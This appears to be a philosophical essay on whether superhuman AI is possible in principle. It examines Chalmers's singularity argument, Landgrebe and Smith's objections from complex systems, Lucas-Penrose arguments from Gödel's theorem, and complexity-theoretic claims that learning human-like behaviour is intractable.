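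In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson says the thesis has held up remarkably well since the 1930s, but that even if true, it is "an empirical truth, not a logical one". Deutsch compares his own principle to the conservation of energy, because no single experiment could refute either one, but physicists can check whether their best theories obey them. Someone who claims the brain is an exception therefore has the burden of providing evidence, though the claim isn't self-contradictory.

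### Physics that a computer can't simulate

One way to meet that burden would be to find a physical process that no computer can simulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several candidates. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start in a computable state and develop in a way no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether nature allows such a starting state. Other researchers have designed computers that would use the effect of gravity on time to solve problems no Turing machine can solve. Others have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain family of models, whether there is a gap above its lowest energy level. These models are rather artificial, and a computer might be able to simulate a system even if it can't answer every question about it.

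A non-computable physical process would count against the argument only if brains used it and needed it for intelligence. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks they do. If he is right, a computer can't do everything a brain does, but that would not rule out superhuman AI. Deutsch points out that if a physical system depended on a function no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Chalmers replies to Penrose that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, so engineers could build machines that use the same process as the brain.

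Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, because machines at the level of a Turing machine can never create anything above that level. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that intelligence varies enormously among systems that compute the same class of functions. If ordinary people are at the Turing level, then so are mice and Einstein, and other systems at that level may be much more intelligent than Einstein.

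### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the argument its most careful form. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence, and AI+ is close to superhuman AI, although Chalmers defines it by a general measure of intelligence and not by a range of tasks. He argues as follows:

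1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.
4. So AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Chalmers qualifies each of these statements with "absent defeaters". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions obey laws. People will be able to emulate this machine, that is, simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If they do, there will be AI. He also argues from the evolution of human intelligence, but in his reply to critics he gives that argument a secondary role.

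Searle and the philosopher Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This leaves the question of consciousness open, as does Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The claim that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain is much less well supported than the rest of the argument. Chalmers derives it from the claims that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes and that simulating them is enough to emulate any machine. But this shows only that a suitable program exists. People would still have to find it, and they might fail, just as nobody could reproduce the waterfall even though physics allows it. Chalmers also cites progress in biology and computing. When the literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex,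 Chalmers allowed about a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates "are not science". They still show how much time his argument allows, and the claim that superhuman AI is possible in principle sets no time limit.

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a plausible example, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. But Chalmers concedes that brain emulation is not clearly extendible, because once an emulation behaves just like the original person, making it more accurate won't make it smarter.

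The best argument for AI relies on a method that doesn't obviously lead to AI+, while the methods that do lead there need a separate argument that they can produce AI. To fill this gap, Chalmers suggests that researchers could modify emulated brains, experiment on them, or run many of them to help develop better methods. This is plausible, since researchers could try thousands of changes on a copy and undo the bad ones, which they can't do with a living person.

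Speed alone might be enough for superhuman AI. Chalmers doesn't count faster thinking as greater intelligence, but superhuman AI only has to be clearly better than people at some tasks. An emulated mathematician running 100 times as fast as the original could do 50 years of work in six months. The first emulations might well run more slowly than a brain, so reaching such speeds also depends on better hardware.

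The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion are mostly about this thesis. Even a 21% gain could be enough for superhuman AI, because the argument for superhuman AI needs only the first two premises.

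To answer people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, Chalmers restates the argument using a particular ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would increase too if they were closely enough related to it. The claim that they are needs evidence, and Chalmers calls this a substantive open question.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves to be proved

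Chalmers qualifies his whole argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog that reported critically on one of his talks, took this to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On this reading, AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it, and the burden of proof is on the sceptic to say what that something is. But the conclusion would then be almost empty, because Chalmers could just as easily argue that people will build a staircase to the moon, absent anything that gets in the way.

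Chalmers rejects this reading in the paper. He defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity to create intelligent systems, and gives disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as examples. A law of nature that made brains impossible to emulate would not be a defeater, because people would then lack the capacity. The phrase therefore spares Chalmers from predicting wars and politics, but he still has to show that people have, or will have, the capacity.

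The boundary between a defeater and a lack of capacity isn't sharp, as Chalmers admits in a footnote about limited resources. Suppose emulating a brain required more energy than people could ever collect. One could call the shortage a defeater that stops people from using a capacity they have, or one could say they never had the capacity. The first description would save the argument by weakening its conclusion. A permanent and unavoidable shortage should count as a barrier if the question is what engineers can achieve.

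Chalmers says opponents should identify where the argument fails, and proponents should argue that no obstacle or defeater will stop it. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he explains that he wanted to make critics say which premise they reject. By his count, only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail.

This request is fair, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument should accept its conclusion. But a sceptic can reject a premise for lack of support without identifying a barrier, and modest doubts about several premises add up. Someone might be 95% sure that the brain is a machine, 80% sure that people could ever emulate it if so, and 95% sure that an emulation would amount to AI. These figures give only a 72% chance that emulation would lead to AI. A sceptic would need a much stronger objection to be 95% confident that AI is impossible,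 especially since there may be other ways to build it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith offer the strongest objection of this kind in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) summarises the objection in two premises: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and such systems cannot be modelled mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. According to the university, Landgrebe and Smith think it is impossible to engineer even a machine that rivals a crow. Their book is about AGI, but if AGI is impossible then so is superhuman AI, which would also have to match people across the full range of their abilities.

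In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) answer the argument from physics by claiming that people can never obtain the equations and starting conditions of a complex system such as the brain. To simulate a brain from basic physics, someone would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting conditions are known.

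This is a good objection to the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain, because Deutsch's principle supports only the claim that a computer could run the program, not that people could write it. Landgrebe and Smith also call the principle a conjecture. This is true but matters less, since they accept that a known system would be computable.

They also object that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not be a model for predicting an open environment. But a brain isn't such a model either. An exact simulation of a good doctor, connected to the same patients, would treat them as well as the doctor does, so if the simulation doesn't have general intelligence, neither does the doctor.

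The mathematical part of their case is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if, for the quantity of interest, the average over one very long run equals the average over many parallel runs. If X(t) is that quantity at time t, and E[X] is its average over the parallel runs, this means

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Rolling a die is ergodic, since one die rolled a million times has about the same average as a million dice rolled once. But suppose people each draw a coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and toss it forever. This process is non-ergodic, because the average across people is 50% heads, yet each person gets either 100% or 0%.

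Landgrebe and Smith borrow another example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as he loses has his wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round. He loses about 5% a round. The table shows what happens to players who start with $100.

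| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | About $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for most of the average. Someone who looked only at the average would badly misjudge a typical player's prospects.

But a non-ergodic process can still be easy to learn. Although each player's wealth is unpredictable, the rule behind it never changes, so a computer given the results of a few hundred rounds would discover both multipliers and find that they are about equally likely. It could then predict that most players will end up poor. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so they need another reason to think that brains and their surroundings are impossible to learn about.

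### Whether a machine has to model a brain

Rapaport, who argued in his debate book that sceptics bear the burden of proof, reviewed the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He finds that they rely on a further premise, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. He thinks emulation is the wrong goal. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also works in the same way. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, for example, and either will do for someone who only needs the list sorted.

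A machine also doesn't need to give exactly the same outputs as any particular person. People answer the same question differently, and Rapaport says that AGI only has to come within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because we already know that rockets work. Conceiving of a method other than emulation doesn't show that it would succeed. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that every method must fail, so they have to rule out the others too.

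Landgrebe and Smith also demand more accuracy of AI than people have. In their book, they say that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have this reliability either. People have to rely on partial models of the world, because nobody could act if they first had to take everything into account.

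The book also argues that approximate models must fail because their results deviate exponentially from reality. Small errors do grow quickly in many complex systems. If an error doubles every second, an initial error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity being measured in 30 seconds, and measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only ten seconds. This is a serious problem for predicting exactly what a particular brain will do. But a weather model that gets next month's storms wrong still produces realistic storms. Similarly, an emulated mathematician might have different ideas from the original and still be a good mathematician. Aaronson lists chaos and unknowable initial conditions among the things to "get out of the way" before discussing the physical Church–Turing thesis.

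So an emulation would need only whatever stores a person's skills and knowledge, rather than the state of all 10²⁶ particles. That store probably includes the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections between cells. There are about a trillion times fewer connections than particles, but measuring them may still be too difficult. A map of the connections may also not be enough, as biologists learned from the nematode worm.

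Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They claim mathematical impossibility, which they define as impossibility for reasons within mathematics, as in Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. But they give no such proof. They argue that no known type of model works for complex systems, which leaves open whether someone will invent one that does. They say this would take a greater revolution than the invention of the calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport observes that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the calculus. He also quotes a textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority, which states that complex systems "are algorithmic".

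Demanding a mathematical proof from every sceptic would be too much, but Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which physicists reject because it violates well-established laws that apply to every design. In their 2026 paper, they write instead of the "in-practice unobtainability" of models. This claim is more defensible, but it concerns what people can do, and no known law supports it.

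### Shifting data and how brains cope

The 2026 paper presents its argument against machine learning as a problem of shifting data. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is its answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how bad the difference is. This average is a reliable guide to future errors only if the future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human affairs they never do, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample can cover. Good results in training therefore guarantee nothing about later performance.

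The program may still work without a guarantee. Suppose it errs on 1% of familiar cases and 30% of new kinds of case, and a tenth of all cases are new. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, which may be better or worse than a person's. Machines' performance on new cases has to be measured, which is why Landgrebe and Smith dispute the evidence from benchmarks.

A program that has learned the rule for addition can add numbers it has never seen, and a Go program constantly meets new positions. Both can handle new cases because the rule that connects each case to the right answer stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that conversation and politics have no such fixed rules. That is partly true, but much stays the same even there, including physics, arithmetic, most of a language's grammar and many human motives. A program can also keep learning after its initial training. For their argument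 to work, the important rules would have to change too quickly for any machine to learn them, but not too quickly for people.

The book applied the same reasoning to conversation, arguing that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport's review, written the year after the book came out, says that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that it doesn't understand what it writes. If programs converse well, the argument should lose some credibility, because it implied that they couldn't.

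The most difficult question for Landgrebe and Smith is how brains cope with non-ergodic processes. They say that the human brain can respond appropriately to these "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. Since they are materialists, they must accept that a physical system with limited experience can deal with a world that keeps changing. If such a world is an obstacle only to computers, then brains must do something that computers can't. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain's behaviour would be computable if people knew its equations and its state.

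Landgrebe and Smith are left with the coherent claim that programs as capable as a brain exist but people can never find one. Many inputs to a hash function can give the same output, for example, and it can still be practically impossible to find any of them. Proponents of superhuman AI therefore can't rely on physics alone, and need some reason to think that finding a suitable program is easier than that. But people don't have to understand a program to find it. Chalmers makes this point to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. A learning algorithm can produce a program whose workings nobody has described. To prove that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no such search can succeed, and the fact that people have failed to write down equations for the brain is very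 weak evidence of that.

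## Arguments from Gödel's theorem

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but they have no theorem showing this. The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought a suitable theorem already existed. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he used a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated precisely enough that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to add and multiply whole numbers has some sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

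Gödel gave every formula and proof a number, so that sentences about numbers could also describe proofs. For a system S, he could then write a sentence G that means, in effect, "S does not prove this sentence". If S proved G, a proof of G would exist, and S, which can check proofs by calculation, would also prove that such a proof exists. This contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

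If S includes the usual principle of mathematical induction, this reasoning can be written as a proof in S of the sentence "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent S can't do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas argued in four steps:

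1. A machine follows definite rules, so the sentences of arithmetic it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do, and minds are not machines.

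Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have a new Gödel sentence. They could also program it to keep adding its Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replied that the machine would need a finite rule for doing this, and that a person could take the rule into account and find a sentence that the whole infinite series leaves out.

Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and he called catching out a single machine a "petty triumph". Lucas replied that he was discussing whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, so a single failure, however trivial, was enough to show a difference.

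The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Superhuman AI, however, has to outperform humans and doesn't need exactly the same abilities. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and a machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence would still match people at virtually all intellectual tasks. He even allowed that a very complicated construction of valves and relays might get the Gödel question right, although he would then have called it a mind and not a machine.

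### Penrose's version

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose argued that seeing the truth of Gödel sentences is only the clearest example of mathematical understanding, and that no computation can reproduce such understanding. If he is right, machines might fail at much more than Gödel sentences.

Bui (2025) quotes the 1994 version of Penrose's argument in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* and argues against Penrose, though Bui also doubts that present neural networks can become AGI. Penrose asks a mathematician to suppose "I am F", where F is a formal system that captures all her ways of establishing mathematical truths. She is sure that her methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so if she is F, then F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must then be sound too, and she can see that its Gödel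 sentence is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although it should capture everything she can establish by supposing that she is F. Penrose concludes that she is not F.

This version has the advantage that she needs only confidence in her own methods and doesn't have to inspect F for consistency.

Penrose inferred that brains use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looked for this process in the collapse of quantum states, which he expects a future theory of quantum gravity to explain, and suggested that tiny tubes inside nerve cells use it. Nobody has such a theory or has observed a non-computable process in a brain, so the case for such a process rests mainly on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

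### Whether people know that they are consistent

The weakest step is the third. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that too, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, summarises the Lucas–Penrose argument as the claim that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. That claim is too weak, because if a person's own reasoning is equivalent to some formal system, the argument works only if she knows that this particular system is consistent.

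Lucas conceded that nobody can formally prove their own consistency. He thought people could still assert it on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible without assuming it and because people resolve to remove contradictions when they find them. But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't establish that there are none, and programmers could give a machine the same policy. Lucas himself recalled that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

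Chalmers argued in 1995 that Penrose's assumption that he knows he is sound leads to a contradiction even without assuming that he is a machine. Consider the sentence "Penrose will never be certain of this sentence". Suppose that Penrose is certain only of truths and knows this about himself. If he became certain of the sentence, it would be false, so he never will. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so once he has followed it he should be certain of it. The paradox has nothing to do with computers, so the natural conclusion is that people don't have this kind of knowledge about themselves.

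Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, disputes the argument by arguing that a formal system can verify its own consistency. His example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Gödel's consistency sentence is about all numbers, and the axioms can't exclude "infinite" numbers that don't encode any real proof. Artemov therefore takes proofs one at a time, using a procedure that, for any proof in the system, constructs a second proof that the first doesn't end in a contradiction. The system can prove that this procedure always works, but it still can't prove Gödel's sentence.

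Artemov concludes that machines don't have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attributed to them. But he admits that a trick procedure passes the same formal test while doing nothing to establish consistency. He excludes it by an informal judgment about which proofs are genuine, and a defender of Lucas could say that machines lack this judgment. A simpler objection to Lucas and Penrose, that people don't know their own consistency either, holds whether or not Artemov is right.

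### Finding the sentence

A person also needs a machine's complete program to construct its Gödel sentence. A short list of axioms is manageable, but a program equivalent to a brain might have to describe some 10¹⁴ connections. At ten connections a second, reading the description once would take more than 300,000 years.

Lucas treated the debate as a game in which his opponent names a particular machine and he looks for a flaw in it. If the opponent can't name a machine without a flaw, Lucas says, the claim that minds are machines is "not proven", and since the opponent necessarily fails, the claim is refuted. His first conclusion follows a reasonable rule about the burden of proof. His second assumes that he could find the flaw in any machine at all, including one as complicated as himself. A machine could match a mind even if nobody can describe that machine. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf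 concluded in 1967 that people may be machines that can't discover which machines they are.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems, and Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas people reject contradictions and won't assert just anything. The systems that logicians study do prove every sentence if they are inconsistent, but a computer doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from what it has asserted. For example, a language model calculates each word by exact rules and can still contradict itself without asserting everything.

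The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved sentences provisionally and drops them if they lead to trouble. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would apply to any fallible machine that corrects itself, but there is a counterexample. Suppose a machine accepts every sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is something it can check by calculation, and then tests each sentence on one number after another. It drops a sentence only when it finds an exception, so it eventually drops every false sentence and keeps every true one. A Gödel sentence has this form, because it means that no number encodes a proof of that sentence in the system. The machine therefore ends up with the right answer about the Gödel sentence of every formal system, although its tests can never establish that a sentence is true.

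More complicated sentences would still defeat this machine. Nobody has shown that people can settle all of those either.

### The halting problem and people

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that he could have used Turing's theorem about the halting problem (telling which programs eventually stop), which is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the reasoning behind Turing's proof to compare an AI with people.

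Let A be an AI that examines a program and answers "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". Let P be a program that runs A on P's own code. If A answers "stops", P runs forever. If A gives either of the other answers, P stops at once. Both definite answers would be wrong, so no A can solve the halting problem. An A that never makes a mistake has to answer "don't know", and then P stops. A person who trusts that A never makes a mistake can prove in a few lines that P stops.

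Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. They call an AI accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A human-level reasoner can solve every case that a person can provably solve. They also prove a version with a time limit of T steps. For some program, the AI needs nearly T steps to establish that the program is still running after T steps, while a person who trusts the AI has a short proof.

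The theorem is sound, but the person's proof that P stops assumes that A is accurate. If A makes mistakes, it might answer "stops", and the proof's conclusion would then be false. A second AI that trusted A could prove that P stops just as easily. A person could also take A's place. If P waits for Alice to type her answer and then does the opposite, Alice can't correctly type "stops", though her colleague Bob may know that P will stop. This doesn't make Bob more intelligent than Alice. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they don't aim to separate every AI from human reasoning.

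People also have trouble with halting problems that nobody designed to trap them. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than 250 years mathematicians couldn't tell whether the program would ever stop.

Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent AI from surpassing people unless people are exempt from it. Fox argues that if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, people can't solve undecidable problems either, even with unlimited time and all the equipment that physics allows. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, concedes that incompleteness also limits human reasoning if that reasoning works as a finite formal system.

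### Recent claims that AGI is uncomputable

*On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence* (Mappouras and Rossides, 2025) claims to prove that no algorithm can be an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown "functional capabilities". The claimed theorem is that an algorithm can combine the functional capabilities it initially has, but cannot demonstrate any others.

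The theorem's significance depends on which abilities count as already present in a program. It is trivial if these include every ability the program could learn, and by that standard a newborn baby's brain could already have the ability to do calculus. If only the abilities that programmers deliberately put in count, then learning programs gain new ones all the time. Combinations of what is already present can also be important discoveries, and AI has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, whether those proofs are combinations or something new.

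Schlereth (2025), in *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, gives a fuller argument, which is worth following from definition to conclusion. The essay defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level. Its theorem is that for any program π and any ε > 0, there is a problem x for which

Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε,

where π(x) is the program's answer, Φ(x) is the best possible answer, and Loss measures how far apart they are. Schlereth takes this to show that AGI is uncomputable.

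The definition requires only human-level answers, but the theorem is about nearly perfect answers to every problem in an infinite space. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without always finding the best move. Schlereth concedes that people who decide non-computable problems "may still be wrong", so people don't meet the theorem's standard either.

In any case, the proof doesn't establish the theorem. It relies on Rice's theorem, which is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A program can still have the property. For example, no program can identify all the programs that always stop, but a program that just prints "hello" and ends always stops.

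The same distinction applies to *The Relativity of AGI*. It proves that, under its own definition, no algorithm can correctly certify for every agent whether that agent is an AGI. The proof assumes that at least one agent is an AGI. Fox even denies that Rice's theorem generally makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent.

Schlereth also argues that a program with a finite set of symbols can't invent a concept that requires new ones, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea of relative time. But Einstein explained relative time in German and algebra, and a finite alphabet is enough to write infinitely many definitions.

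### The effect on the burden of proof

Rapaport demands a mathematical argument from anyone who says cognition isn't computable, and Lucas and Penrose deserve credit for trying to provide one. If they had succeeded, people who think a computer can reproduce a mind would have had to find a mistake in the argument or give up their view. But the argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown that they do, so it doesn't meet the burden of proving impossibility.

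The failure of the argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't show that human thought is computable, and it doesn't affect the case for other kinds of barrier. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that superhuman AI is impossible, with 5% for the kind of barrier Penrose describes and 15% for everything else. If she rules out Penrose's barrier entirely, her estimate falls only to 15/95, or about 16%.

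## Arguments from computational complexity and learning theory

A task that a computer can do in principle may still take longer than the age of the universe. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a task requires grow with its size. A sceptic can therefore accept that thought is computable and reject the arguments from Gödel's theorem, but still hold that nobody could produce a mind in the time available. In *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, Iris van Rooij (2018) quotes Aaronson's view that efficiency matters philosophically as well as practically.

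### What computers can do in reasonable time

Suppose someone is planning a party, and each friend sets a three-part condition, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". At least one part of every condition must hold. Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions is an example of a problem called 3-SAT. With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ lists. For 100 guests, a computer checking a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. An algorithm that took n³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second.

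Computer scientists classify such problems as follows:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because checking a proposed guest list is easy.
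- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as 3-SAT, is NP-complete.

Nobody knows whether P equals NP, but most computer scientists think they differ. If they do, NP-hard problems are intractable, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

This is a statement about the worst case, meaning that no fast algorithm handles every instance, but many instances may still be easy. For example, if each friend's condition has only two parts, the problem is 2-SAT, which is in P. *Scaling-up AI Systems* (Selman, Gomes and Williams, 2017) lists deep learning among the NP-complete problems, next to scheduling. Engineers still train neural networks every day, because they don't need the best possible network and nobody has chosen their data to make training hard.

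A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory therefore has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. That claim is too strong, since online security depends on problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. But anyone who uses complexity theory to argue that AI is limited has to show that the relevant tasks are hard in the cases that matter.

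### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to do this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program that behaves like a person exists, but they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable.

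They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation, written as n binary digits, and b is something a person did in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

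Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to do better. This margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If people might show two out of ten behaviours in each situation, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², A has to be human-like only 20.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

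According to the "Ingenia Theorem", even this is intractable. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, for which Shuichi Hirahara proved a hardness result in 2022. Someone receives samples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts y perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The proof then has four steps:

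1. Suppose that some fast method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as a situation and y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples, and repeat the procedure several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if that problem is intractable, M can't exist.

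Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call existing systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always expose them. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the theorem by learning each mental ability separately, because quickly combining the parts would be a quick way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

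Even if all this were right, it would not rule out superhuman AI. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what people do, but a superhuman machine only has to do the same tasks at least as well. A chess program that always played moves no person would consider would fail her test even if it won every game.

### Arbitrary data and human data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step of the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy notes that their appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution".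 There may be no fast method that can do this, but this is the problem of learning any pattern from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are too hard to learn.

The proof would also rule out things that machines have already learned. It doesn't depend on the behaviours being human, so Guerzhoy replaces them with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether it is an easy 2-SAT problem.

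The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, so success with photographs of a fixed size doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem has no consequences for a system of any particular size unless somebody calculates how large n must be before learning becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that actual systems fail even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. Suppose a language model has to choose the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and people might use any of 500 words at that point. A random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, and current models do far better than that.

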